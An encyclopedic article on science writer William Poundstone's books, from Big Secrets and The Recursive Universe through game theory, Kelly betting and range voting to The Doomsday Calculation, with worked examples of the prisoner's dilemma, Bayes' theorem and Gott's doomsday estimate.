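# William Poundstone: his career as a science writer and his path to The Doomsday Calculation

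## From physics at MIT to books on secrets and paradoxes, 1983 to 1990

William Poundstone (born 1955) is an American author of popular nonfiction whose subjects include trade secrets, logical paradoxes, game theory, betting, voting and prediction. He appears in discussions of human extinction mainly because of *The Doomsday Calculation* (2019), which explains the doomsday argument to general readers. This is the claim that our position among all humans who will ever live is evidence about how soon humanity will end. The argument is a puzzle about how much a small piece of evidence can prove, and it relies on almost no facts about wars, plagues or asteroids. Poundstone had been writing about puzzles of that sort for some thirty years before he took up this one.

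Poundstone comes from Morgantown, West Virginia, and "studied physics at MIT", according to his biography on Edge, a website where scientists and writers publish essays. The encyclopedia.com entry *Poundstone, William 1955-* states only that he "attended" MIT, and neither source lists a degree. The Kirkus review *Labyrinths of Reason* (1988) called him a "physicist/philosopher", a generous label, since the jobs in the encyclopedia entry are all in writing, editing and television. In an interview with the mathematics blog MathTango, *William Poundstone... Eclectic Writer and Paula's Cousin!* (2014), he said he had spent a year as an editor at Brentwood Publishing, a now defunct producer of trade journals. There he learned points of usage he hadn't been taught in school, such as when to write "that" and when to write "which".

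### Secrets and interview puzzles

His first book, *Big Secrets* (1983), promised "the uncensored truth" about things the public was never supposed to know. Poundstone wrote about the ingredients of Coca-Cola and Kentucky Fried Chicken batter, and about ways to cheat a lie detector or the Rorschach ink blot test. He also explained some famous stage illusions. Martin Gardner, the best-known American writer on mathematical puzzles, recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1989 that this annoyed professional magicians. *Bigger Secrets* (1986) covered the filling of Twinkies and the supposed subliminal messages on records, and *Biggest Secrets* followed in 1993. The series brought him a mass readership and then television work. He was a coproducer and later a producer at a Los Angeles company, and ABC broadcast the specials *Secrets Revealed* (1994) and *More Secrets Revealed* (1995). In *The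 Ultimate* (1990), which has the same magazine-like appeal, Poundstone applied statistics to barroom arguments, such as who was the greatest ballplayer or which American zoo is best.

Poundstone later applied the secrets formula to hiring in a series of books. *How Would You Move Mount Fuji?* (2003) revealed more than thirty-five puzzles that Microsoft gave job applicants, including which US state they would eliminate if they had to, and suggested ways to answer. He dedicated the sequel, *Are You Smart Enough to Work at Google?* (2012, according to the book list on his website), to Gardner's memory. *How Do You Fight a Horse-Sized Duck?* came out in 2021.

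### *The Recursive Universe*

The themes that lead to the doomsday book begin with his second book, *The Recursive Universe* (1984). It opens in the early 1950s with the mathematician John von Neumann "toying with the idea of machines that make machines", and its last words are "Creation can be simple", as LibraryThing's *The Recursive Universe* records. Between the two stands the Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Life is a game only in name, because nobody plays against anybody. It runs on an endless grid of squares, or cells, each of them either live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones, and at each step all the cells change together by these rules:

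- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A live cell with fewer than two live neighbours, or more than three, dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

In a row of three live cells, each end cell touches only one live cell, so both ends die. The middle cell touches two and survives. The empty squares directly above and below the middle cell each touch all three live cells, so both come to life. No other empty square touches more than two. After one step the row has become a column, and by the same count the column becomes a row again at the second step.

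```
start      step 1     step 2
. . .      . # .      . . .
# # #      . # .      # # #
. . .      . # .      . . .
```

Players call this pattern the blinker, and it flips back and forth forever. When three cells form an L, each touches the other two, so all three survive. The empty corner touches all three, so it fills in, making a square of four cells that never changes. Conway wanted rules that would make such outcomes hard to foresee. In *The Game of Life, Part I*, the article that introduced the game to the public, Martin Gardner (1970) reported two of Conway's aims. No starting pattern should allow a simple proof that it grows without limit, but some patterns should appear to grow that way.

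Von Neumann had asked what a machine needs in order to build a copy of itself. If it needs a complete plan of itself, that plan would seem to have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end, because the plan is part of the machine. Von Neumann escaped this regress by using one tape of instructions twice. The machine first follows the instructions to build a new body, then copies the tape without following it and adds the copy to the new body. Living cells use DNA in much the same way, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

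To show that the scheme worked, von Neumann laid it out on a grid whose cells could each be in any of 29 states. Conway wanted fewer states and rules, according to Stanford University's *The Game of Life*, and Life has two states. Getting from blinkers to self-copying machines requires small patterns called gliders, which travel across the grid, and "guns", which send out new gliders at regular intervals. A stream of gliders can carry signals like pulses in a wire. Collisions between streams can act as the logic gates of a computer, and other collisions can shift or build objects. With a computer, a tape and a means of construction, von Neumann's machine becomes possible in Life. Conway proved this in 1982, and Poundstone's book explains the proof in detail, as the programmer Amanda Ghassaei (2020) noted in an essay on machines built in Life.

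In 1984 this was a proof that such a pattern could exist, but nobody had built one. Dave Greene built the first Life pattern that makes a complete copy of itself, including its tape, in November 2013. Dover happened to reprint Poundstone's book the same year.

The same construction provides a basis for the "limits" in the book's subtitle, *Cosmic Complexity and the Limits of Scientific Knowledge*. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Since any computer can be built in Life, no general method can tell whether a given pattern will ever appear on the grid. Even someone who knew every law of this small universe and its exact starting state would have no general way to answer such questions about its future.

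Life demonstrates that very simple laws can permit self-reproduction and great complexity, but not that the physics of the real universe works this way. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose reviewed the book in the New York Times Book Review in March 1985. He found it "fascinating, compelling and instructive" but "sometimes frustrating and irritating to read", and faulted some of the explanations of physics, according to *Poundstone, William 1955-*. Other newspaper reviewers were warmer, and Lee Dembart of the Los Angeles Times called the book a tour de force.

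### *Labyrinths of Reason*

In the 2014 interview, MathTango asked how Poundstone had got from physics at MIT to philosophy and psychology. He saw little gap between them. *Labyrinths of Reason* (1988), he said, is about "how we know what we know", a question physicists can never avoid. His example was the quark, the constituent of protons and neutrons, which physicists adopted as a mental shorthand. Nobody can see or isolate a quark, but physicists who pretend that quarks exist can correctly predict the behaviour of particles that instruments do detect. "So it started out as fiction and became 'nonfiction'", Poundstone said, or "at least, we agree to call it that."

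One of the book's puzzles, which goes back to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, concerns the same point. Suppose everything in the universe doubled in size overnight. Poincaré held that nobody could notice, because every ruler would have doubled along with whatever it measured. But the doubling could be detected if masses and the law of gravity stayed the same. The Earth's surface would be twice as far from its centre, so gravity there would fall to a quarter of its former strength. A pendulum, now twice as long and under weaker gravity, would take nearly three times as long to swing. Anyone with a different kind of clock could notice the discrepancy, unless that clock had slowed by the same factor. To keep the doubling hidden, masses and forces would also have to change in the right proportions, and it is then doubtful that "everything has doubled" describes any change at all.

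The chapters on evidence come closest to Poundstone's later work on doomsday. The philosopher Carl Hempel observed that "all crows are black" is logically the same statement as "no nonblack object is a crow". A red apple fits the second version, so it ought to count in favour of the first, which seems absurd. Poundstone pairs this with Paul Berent's case of the 99-foot man. Someone who believes that all men are less than 100 feet tall meets a man of 99 feet. The man fits the hypothesis, yet meeting him should make the believer less sure of it. In The New York Review of Books, Gardner describes the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's remedy, which is to judge a hypothesis on all the relevant evidence, never on just one instance that fits it.

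Even pure logic has practical limits. Contradictory premises imply any conclusion, so a careful reasoner should first check that a set of beliefs is consistent. But 100 yes-or-no facts have about 10^30 combinations of true and false, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. Faster methods exist, but in hard cases every method known when Poundstone wrote still took time that grew exponentially with the number of facts. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Through the Twilight Zone, or, Que sais-je?* (1998), found it odd that Poundstone uses well-established results in logic and computing to undermine the reader's trust in well-established results. Shalizi nonetheless thought the book was clearly the best popular one on analytical philosophy.

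The last chapter is on Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb thought up in 1960. Two boxes are in front of you. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only B. The day before, a being with an excellent record of predicting such choices studied your brain. It put the million in B if it expected you to take only B, and left B empty if it expected you to take both. The being has now gone away, and you know all of this.

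| Your choice | Being expected "B only" | Being expected "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking only B is based on past results. In Gardner's version, you have watched a hundred people choose before you. Those who took only B became millionaires, and those who took both left with $1,000. If the being is right 90 percent of the time, people who take only B average $900,000, and people who take both average $101,000. Taking only B has the higher average as long as the being is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

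The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so your choice can't change what is in box B. Taking both gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. You are $1,000 better off either way, and a friend who could see into box B would always tell you to take both.

People who take only box B treat their choice as evidence about what is in it, while people who take both boxes consider only what their choice can cause. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who introduced the problem to other philosophers about ten years after Newcomb conceived it, insisted that a solution has to show what is wrong with the opposing argument, and that repeating one side's case more forcefully settles nothing. Gardner had featured the problem in Scientific American and received more than a thousand letters, but Nozick went through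 them and found no solution. In 1989 Gardner judged that philosophers who had written on the problem were about evenly split.

*Labyrinths of Reason* discusses machine minds. One chapter covers the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's argument that running a program is not understanding. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for matching symbols. The answers look fluent to people outside, but the person understands none of them, and Searle held that a computer is in the same position. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Highways and Byways of the Mind* (1989), Poundstone also asks whether a pocket calculator's circuits have any awareness of doing arithmetic. Gardner, Shalizi, Kirkus Reviews and the Los Angeles Times did not list the doomsday argument among the book's topics. That fits the date, since the astrophysicist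 J. Richard Gott did not publish his version of the argument until 1993.

### The Pulitzer claim

Publishers' notes on Poundstone often mention the Pulitzer Prize. According to Macmillan's *William Poundstone*, *Labyrinths of Reason* and *The Recursive Universe* "were both nominated" for it, and interviewers have repeated the claim. It is wrong by the prize administrators' definition, because neither book was a finalist. Since 1980 the administrators have announced the finalists in each category and reserved the term "nominee" for them. They call any other submitted work an "entry", and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Frequently Asked Questions* discourages authors from calling an entry a nomination.

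Poundstone was not a finalist for either book. The 1985 general nonfiction prize, for books published in 1984, went to Studs Terkel, with Donald Keene and Jonathan Kwitny as finalists. Neil Sheehan won in 1989, and the other finalists were McGeorge Bundy, Timothy Ferris and Howard Kohn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Non-Winning Pulitzer Finalists Listed* that year. Most likely his publishers entered both books and later described the entries as nominations. The Pulitzer office releases no information about entrants, so outsiders cannot confirm that the books were entered.

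## Books on conflict, Carl Sagan, betting and voting, 1992 to 2010

*Prisoner's Dilemma* (1992) centers on John von Neumann, whose self-copying machine appears in *The Recursive Universe*. The book combines his life with a history of the early Cold War and an introduction to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Von Neumann worked out much of the theory between the 1920s and the 1940s. According to the book's Spanish edition, *El dilema del prisionero* (Poundstone, 1995), he was not much good at poker, but the bluffing fascinated him.

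Poundstone introduces such choices with a puzzle from Gregory Stock's *The Book of Questions*. You and someone you love sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Both of you will die in an hour unless one of you presses. Whoever presses first dies at once and saves the other. You will both race to press if each wants to save the other. If each wants to live, you will both wait for the other to give in, but plan to press at the last instant because dying alone is still better than dying together. Who lives then depends on your reaction times and the accuracy of the clock.

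### The prisoner's dilemma and the RAND experiment

In the game of the book's title, police hold two suspects in separate cells and invite each to testify against the other. The sentences are those in *Poundstone, William 1955-*:

| | B stays silent | B testifies |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A 1 year, B 1 year | A 3 years, B free |
| A testifies | A free, B 3 years | A 2 years, B 2 years |

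If B stays silent, A serves a year by staying silent too and goes free by testifying. If B testifies, A serves three years by staying silent and two by testifying. A does better by testifying in both cases, and so does B. Two suspects who reason this way serve two years each, when they would have served one year each if both had stayed silent. The reasoning has the same form as the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

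A prisoner's dilemma is any situation in which each player most prefers to betray a cooperative partner, then mutual cooperation, then mutual betrayal, and least prefers to cooperate alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of two people who each prefer the other's cap to their own, but would most like to have both. Each therefore keeps their own cap, and they don't swap even though both wanted to.

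Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried such a game on real players in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a California think tank that worked on military strategy. They wanted to know whether people would end up at what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. One subject was the economist Armen Alchian, as Econlib (2013) recounts, and the other was the mathematician John Williams. The two played 100 rounds and communicated only through their moves. The payoffs, in pennies, favoured Williams:

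| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | Alchian ½, Williams 1 | Alchian −1, Williams 2 |
| Alchian defects | Alchian 1, Williams −1 | Alchian 0, Williams ½ |

To defect is to betray the other player, and here too it pays each player more whatever the other does. If both men had always defected, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents, whereas always cooperating would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents, according to Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993). Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78. All four totals are possible only if both men cooperated in 60 rounds, both defected in 14, Williams alone cooperated in 18 and Alchian alone cooperated in 8.

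The players also kept notes. Alchian at first expected both of them to defect, while Williams saw early that cooperation was worthwhile and offered it. After they settled into cooperating, Alchian still defected occasionally because he resented his smaller share. Williams retaliated on the next move and wrote "The stinker" in his log. They cooperated from round 83 to round 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both did in round 100.

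According to a well-known argument, Alchian and Williams should never have cooperated. Nobody can punish a betrayal in round 100, so both players should defect then. Play in round 99 therefore can't affect round 100, so both should defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two players who followed this argument would have earned 50 cents between them, less than half of what Alchian and Williams earned together.

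Flood and Dresher saw the result as evidence against the equilibrium theory. John Nash, who developed the theory, replied that the hundred rounds were one long game in which each player could reward or punish the other's earlier choices. In such a game, cooperating until the other player defects and then always defecting is very nearly an equilibrium, and it is an exact one if nobody knows when play will stop. Nash suggested that a proper test would rotate the players and keep everyone's choices secret until the end. Flood and Dresher printed his comments but did not change their minds. Nash's argument was stronger, because a single pair of repeat players can show little about how people behave when they meet only once.

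Both experimenters told Poundstone they had hoped somebody would "resolve" the dilemma with a better theory. Nobody did, and Poundstone called the dilemma "a demonstration of what's wrong with theory, and indeed, the world." Later in 1950, the mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Poundstone also credits Tucker with the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia used to do the same, but now describes this as doubtful because the phrase isn't in the original handout for Tucker's talk and its first known appearance in print was in 1957.

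### Preventive war and the arms race

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Each superpower could soon hope to destroy the other in a surprise attack, and each had reason to fear one. Suppose each side would most like to strike without being struck, would next prefer peace, and would rather exchange blows than be the only victim. Striking first is then the better choice whatever the other side does, just as testifying is in the prisoner's dilemma.

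Some very able people favoured "preventive war". In 1947 the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept a world government under American leadership or face nuclear attack. Von Neumann favoured attacking without an ultimatum. According to American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Life magazine quoted him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Poundstone stresses that both men saw preventive war as a matter of logic, and in January 1948 Russell compared the argument to a mathematical proof.

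The Publishers Weekly review of *Prisoner's Dilemma* goes further and describes Western policy as "formed around" game theory at RAND and other think tanks. The dates don't support this in the case of preventive war. Russell was arguing for it more than two years before Flood and Dresher ran their experiment, and the United States never adopted it. The prisoner's dilemma describes the trap better than it explains how anyone got into it. Even the description doesn't fit a government that prefers peace to an unanswered first strike, whether from conscience or from fear that some enemy missiles would survive.

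The later chapters cover related games. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. A crash is the worst result for both, so a driver who is sure the other won't swerve should swerve, whereas a prisoner who is sure the other will betray him should betray him too. Poundstone discusses the Cuban missile crisis in the same chapter. He compares arms races to the economist Martin Shubik's dollar auction, in which the highest bidder wins a dollar but the second-highest must also pay. Someone who has bid 90 cents against a rival's 95 will lose 90 cents by stopping, but can break even by winning with a bid of a dollar. The rival would then lose 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by winning with a bid of $1.05. The bidding can continue this way well past a dollar.

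Poundstone explains tit for tat, a strategy for repeated prisoner's dilemmas that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. American Heritage credits Poundstone with explaining the "best strategy" for these games, though no strategy does best against every opponent, and his book has a section on tit for tat's difficulties. Andrew Hodges, in the New York Times Book Review, found the book's originality in its "colorful synthesis" of logic with history and biography. Plus' review *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2005) calls the book easier to read than many popular books on mathematics.

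### *Carl Sagan: A Life in the Cosmos*

Poundstone published his only full biography, a life of the astronomer and television presenter Carl Sagan, in 1999, three years after Sagan died. Keay Davidson published another Sagan biography at the same time. Both interviewed two of Sagan's three wives, his sister, his adult sons, and many friends and opponents. Both also revealed that Sagan was the anonymous "Mr. X" who had praised marijuana in a 1971 book. When asked whether this damaged Sagan's intellectual integrity, Poundstone replied that von Neumann drank heavily, but "no one says von Neumann's theorems can't be trusted."

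Reviewers disagreed about which biographer was better on the science. American Scientist's *Carl Sagan, Carl Sagan* (2000) preferred Poundstone, as did the planetary scientist David Morrison, one of Sagan's first doctoral students, in *Man for the Cosmos* (2007). Morrison also noted that neither biographer said much about Sagan as a sceptic. The physicist Fred Bortz, in *Carl Sagan*, found Davidson more complete on the science and Poundstone sharper on personal relationships. He also observed that Davidson tends to state a conclusion and then support it, while Poundstone sets out the evidence and leaves readers to judge. Kirkus Reviews' *Carl Sagan* called Poundstone's biography "readable and comprehensive".

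Sagan's interest in how long civilisations last went back to a meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, in 1961, where a dozen scientists discussed the search for extraterrestrial life. The astronomer Frank Drake opened it by writing an equation on the blackboard, as Drake recalled in Science News' *The Drake Equation Turns 50*:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect now, and R is the number of suitable stars that form each year. The next factors are the fraction of those stars that have planets (fp), the number of habitable planets around each such star (ne), the fraction of those planets where life begins (fl), the fraction of those where intelligence evolves (fi), and the fraction of those where somebody builds detectable technology (fc). L is the average number of years for which such a civilisation stays detectable. Drake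 estimated that the factors before L multiply to about one new civilisation a year, which makes N roughly equal to L. According to Billings (2013), in *The 1961 conference where brilliant scientists came together to discuss the search*, he guessed that L was 10,000 years, which would give 10,000 civilisations, or one for every ten million stars.

Sagan's guess was much higher because he thought some civilisations might last almost forever, and a few of those would greatly raise the average. If 99 civilisations in every 100 destroyed themselves within a century and the other survived for a billion years, L would be about ten million years. In *Cosmos* (1980), Sagan calculated that the galaxy would have about ten civilisations if nearly all of them destroy themselves soon after acquiring the technology, and millions if one in a hundred doesn't. With only one known civilisation to go on, nobody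 could choose between these answers. American Scientist's reviewer complained that Sagan "wanted to have it both ways", arguing from the equation that life is everywhere and then playing the equation down as an "entertainment".

Nuclear war was an obvious way for a civilisation to end early. Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon had calculated how far volcanic dust cools the Earth, usually by a fraction of a degree, and their results agreed with measurements. Sagan (1983) told Parade magazine's readers in *Nuclear Winter* that the three then joined Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years, to study the soil that nuclear explosions would throw into the air. Smoke from burning cities would darken the sky further, and the resulting cold could ruin harvests far from any target. They wrote the resulting paper with Thomas Ackerman, and it is known as TTAPS after the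 five authors' initials. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned World About Nuclear Winter*, Sagan was listed last but became the paper's public face, and he intervened with a nervous NASA director who had objected to the work.

Publishers Weekly's *Carl Sagan* (1999) notes that Poundstone explains why Sagan warned of nuclear winter despite weaknesses in the theory. American Scientist said more bluntly that Sagan played down the ambiguities of early computer models to lobby for arms reduction. Bortz defended him by arguing that even a small probability of such a large catastrophe should weigh on policy. This is a good argument for taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't justify presenting the models as more certain than they were. In 1991 Sagan used the same ideas to warn of climatic damage from burning oil wells in Kuwait. Discover (1992) reported that the original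 modellers had expected 75 to 90 percent of the smoke from a nuclear war to stay in the atmosphere because they believed oily soot and water don't mix. But rain washed out much of the Kuwaiti smoke, and the weather outside the region hardly changed. The episode hurt Sagan's reputation, though it was a poor test of nuclear winter because the Kuwaiti smoke never rose as high as smoke from burning cities might.

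### *Fortune's Formula*

Poundstone told MathTango in 2014 that he had planned to follow his book on Sagan with a "standard" biography of Claude Shannon. Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, had founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably. The plan "evolved into" *Fortune's Formula* (2005), which is about what Poundstone called "just a tangent" of Shannon's best-known achievements. The tangent began with a 1956 paper by John Kelly, a Bell Labs physicist, on how much a gambler with a reliable but imperfect tip should bet. Kelly wanted to call the paper "Information Theory and Gambling", but executives at AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, rejected the title.

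The Kelly formula is

f = (bp − q)/b

where f is the share of your money to stake, b is the profit on each dollar staked if you win, p is the probability of winning, and q is the probability of losing, or 1 − p. Suppose you can bet at even money, so that b is 1, and you win 55 percent of the time. Then f is 0.55 − 0.45, or 10 percent. The table gives the results of staking other shares, starting with $1,000 and assuming exactly 55 wins and 45 losses in 100 bets. The order of wins and losses makes no difference.

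| Share staked | Growth per bet | $1,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.4% | $1,455 |
| 10% | +0.5% | $1,650 |
| 20% | about 0 | $986 |
| 40% | −4.4% | $11 |

A favourable bet can ruin you if you stake too much, because gains and losses multiply. If you stake 10 percent of your money each time, one win and one loss leave you with 1.1 × 0.9, or 99 percent, of what you had. If you stake 40 percent, they leave you with 1.4 × 0.6, or 84 percent. This loss grows with the stake, and at a stake of about 20 percent it cancels your whole advantage. Kelly's formula gives the f that maximises the average logarithm of your wealth, p log(1 + bf) + q log(1 − f).

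Kelly linked this growth rate to Shannon's theory by showing that it also measures information. A wire carrying tips on even-money bets, 55 percent of them correct, has a capacity of about 0.0072 bits per tip. With the best strategy, a gambler's money then grows by a factor of 2 to the power 0.0072 per bet, which is the 0.5 percent in the table. Kelly also proved that a bettor using his strategy would almost certainly overtake anyone using an essentially different one over a very long series of bets.

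Paul Samuelson, the leading American economist of the time, accepted the mathematics but denied that it told anyone how to invest. No one can keep betting forever, and even after 100 of the bets above, the Kelly bettor has about a 31 percent chance of being behind. More fundamentally, the right stake depends on how much you mind losing. Kelly's rule suits someone who would be as sorry to have their money halved as pleased to have it doubled. On a simple scale where halving hurts twice as much as doubling pleases, the right stake is about 5 percent, however many bets lie ahead. Someone who cares only about average dollars should stake everything every time. Ten such bets multiply the average by 2.6, but only because about one bettor in 400 ends up with 1,024 times the original stake while all the others lose everything.

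Kelly had partly answered this in 1956, when he wrote that the logarithm entered his argument because growth compounds, not because of any assumption about what money is worth to the gambler. Defenders such as the mathematician Edward Thorp add that cautious people can bet less. Half the Kelly stake keeps three-quarters of the growth, with swings about half as large. The Kelly stake is the most that anyone seeking long-run growth has reason to bet, since a higher stake brings more risk and less growth. Samuelson was still right that wanting the fastest growth is a preference, and no theorem proves that everyone should have it.

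Thorp is the book's best evidence that the method works in practice. He had worked out how to win at blackjack by counting cards, and Claude and Betty Shannon joined him on an early trip to Las Vegas. His hedge fund later returned 15.1 percent a year for 19 years, according to American Scientist (2005). The formula doesn't fully explain his success, because he first had to find bets in his favour. The mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp, who wrote the review, said that estimating the chances is the other main part of an investor's problem, and thought Poundstone should have been more explicit about it. A bettor who stakes 10 percent of his money on what he thinks is a 55 percent chance will lose about 0.5 percent per bet if the chance is really 50 percent.

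Berlekamp recommended the later chapters of *Fortune's Formula*, on financial mathematics, but thought Poundstone had strayed too far into gangsters and scams, leaving readers to wonder "how much is fact". Kirkus Reviews (2005) enjoyed those stories and repeated the claim that a Kelly bettor can never lose the whole bankroll, which is true only if money can be divided indefinitely. Amazon's editors made the book their top nonfiction choice of 2005, according to Edge. An expanded edition with a new preface and sixty additional pages came out on 9 December 2025 (William Poundstone, *Expanded 20th Anniversary Edition of "Fortune's Formula" Arrives Dec. 9, 2025*).

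### *Gaming the Vote*

In *Gaming the Vote* (2008), Poundstone argues that the usual American way of counting votes often elects the wrong person. Suppose 100 people vote, and each names only a first choice:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Adams | Baker | Clark |
| 35 | Baker | Clark | Adams |
| 25 | Clark | Baker | Adams |

Adams wins with 40 votes, although 60 of the 100 voters would rather have Baker. If Clark withdrew, Baker would beat Adams by 60 to 40, so Clark is a "spoiler". Poundstone counts at least five presidential elections that the second most popular candidate won because of a spoiler. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, while the Green candidate Ralph Nader received more than 97,000 there. Poundstone describes political consultants helping minor candidates onto the ballot to draw votes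 from a stronger opponent.

Letting voters rank the candidates solves the problem in this example, since Baker beats each rival one to one. But the economist Kenneth Arrow, who began the work at RAND in the late 1940s, proved that no system of ranking can be perfect. With three or more candidates, no rule for turning voters' rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

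- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how voters rank those two against each other.
- No single voter's ranking always decides the result.

The ordinary count breaks the third condition, because Clark's presence reverses the order of Adams and Baker even though no voter's opinion of either has changed. One-to-one contests can fail in another way, by producing no consistent group ranking. If three voters rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

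The entry *Poundstone, William 1955-* attributes the spoiler effect to Arrow's theorem, but the spoiler in the table comes from counting only first choices. Arrow showed that every ranked system must fail for some set of ballots, but not that all systems fail equally often or that fair elections are impossible. His theorem doesn't apply to systems in which voters score candidates instead of ranking them.

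Poundstone's preferred system, range voting, is of that kind. Voters give every candidate a score, say from 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. Suppose the 40 Adams voters give Adams 10, Baker 4 and Clark 0. The 35 Baker voters give Baker 10, Clark 5 and Adams 0, and the 25 Clark voters give Clark 10, Baker 7 and Adams 0. Baker wins with 685 points to Clark's 425 and Adams's 400. Baker would still win if Clark withdrew, provided voters kept their other scores the same. Poundstone relied on computer simulations by the mathematician Warren Smith, in which range voting left voters more satisfied on average than other systems did, whether they voted honestly or tactically. Smith's result depends on adding up different people's satisfaction on one scale, which many economists think is meaningless.

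A more practical objection is that range voting rewards exaggeration. Suppose that in a two-way race 60 voters give Adams 10 and Baker 7, while 40 give Baker 10 and Adams 0. Baker wins by 820 to 600, although a majority prefers Adams. If the 60 had given Baker 0 instead of an honest 7, Adams would have won by 600 to 400. Once voters learn this, many will use only the top and bottom scores. Range voting then turns into approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable. That would still improve on the ordinary count, since Clark's supporters could mark Baker as well, but it would lose the finer information in the scores.

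Publishers Weekly praised the book's "lively, accessible mix of high theory and low politics". Poundstone is on the advisory board of the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting. His next book, *Priceless* (2010), is about the psychology of prices, and in 2011 he won an award for financial journalism from New York's society of public accountants.

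## The Doomsday Calculation and his verdict on the argument, 2019

Poundstone posted *The Doomsday Calculation: FAQ* on his website shortly before the book came out on 4 June 2019. In it, he wrote that he finds subjects for popular science books by looking for topics on which many smart people disagree. Several physicists and a philosopher had put forward the doomsday argument, and an even larger group of prominent people had attacked it as a fallacy. Poundstone worked on the book for more than two years. At first he thought the argument was "completely nuts", with a conclusion so absurd that the seemingly logical reasoning had to contain a mistake. He put "calculation" in the title because it sounded catchier than "argument".

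Oneworld published the book in Britain as *How To Predict Everything*, according to the Science Focus Podcast, a title that better fits its range. Poundstone applies the same reasoning to extraterrestrials, the multiverse, computer simulations and the stock market. He reports in *The Doomsday Calculation* (2019) that most stocks on the main American exchanges between 1926 and 2015 did worse than Treasury bills, and that their median life there was barely seven years. Indexes such as the S&P 500 hide this because they quickly drop companies that stop doing well.

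### Bayes' theorem

The argument uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. Thomas Bayes, a British minister, devised it in the 18th century. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, meaning the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in. Suppose that one woman in a hundred has breast cancer, and that a mammogram gives the right result 90 percent of the time, whether or not the woman has the disease. Among 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, 99 also test positive. So only 9 of the 108 women with a positive result have cancer, or 1 in 12. (Kirkus Reviews' *The Doomsday Calculation* retells this case but gives the answer as 1 in 9, which is a slip.)

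The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the test, the odds of cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is nine times as likely for a woman with cancer as for a woman without it, so the odds become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11.

### Gott's method and the 760 years

J. Richard Gott's version of the argument began at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when he was travelling around Europe after college. Carlton Caves (2000) quotes Gott's account from The New Yorker in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. Gott saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he assumed it was equally likely to come at any point in the Wall's history, with a 50 percent chance of coming in the middle half. At the start of the middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past. At the end, it would be a third as long. The Wall was eight years old, so Gott told a friend that it had a 50 percent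 chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

For 95 percent confidence, Gott excludes the first and last fortieth of the total history. If one fortieth has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and if only one fortieth remains, the future is 1/39 as long. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so the Copernican method gives it a 95 percent chance of lasting another 5,100 to 7.8 million years. The method gives a chance of 1/(1 + Y) that the future will be at least Y times as long as the past. When Y is 1, the chance is one half, so the median forecast for our species is another 200,000 years.

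Poundstone's figure is much smaller because he counts births instead of years. In *A math equation that predicts the end of humanity* (2019), his essay for Vox, he estimates that about 100 billion people have been born so far and that about 130 million are born each year. The argument gives even odds that at least another 100 billion people will be born, which would take 769 years at that rate. Poundstone gives the figure as "about 760". He also presented the argument to readers of The Wall Street Journal that year.

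The two clocks give different results because the birth rate has been uneven. A hundred billion births in 200,000 years is an average of 500,000 a year, and people are now born 260 times as fast. Humanity is therefore using up its "second half" 260 times faster on the birth clock than on the calendar. The birth clock is the better choice if you reason as if you were a random human, because a random human is more likely to live in a century with many people than in one with few.

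Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* repeated the calculation in 2026 with 117 billion past births and 132 million a year:

| Clock | Median future | 50% range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, 200,000 years | 200,000 years | 67,000 to 600,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million |
| Births, Poundstone's figures | 769 years | 256 to 2,308 | 20 to 30,000 |
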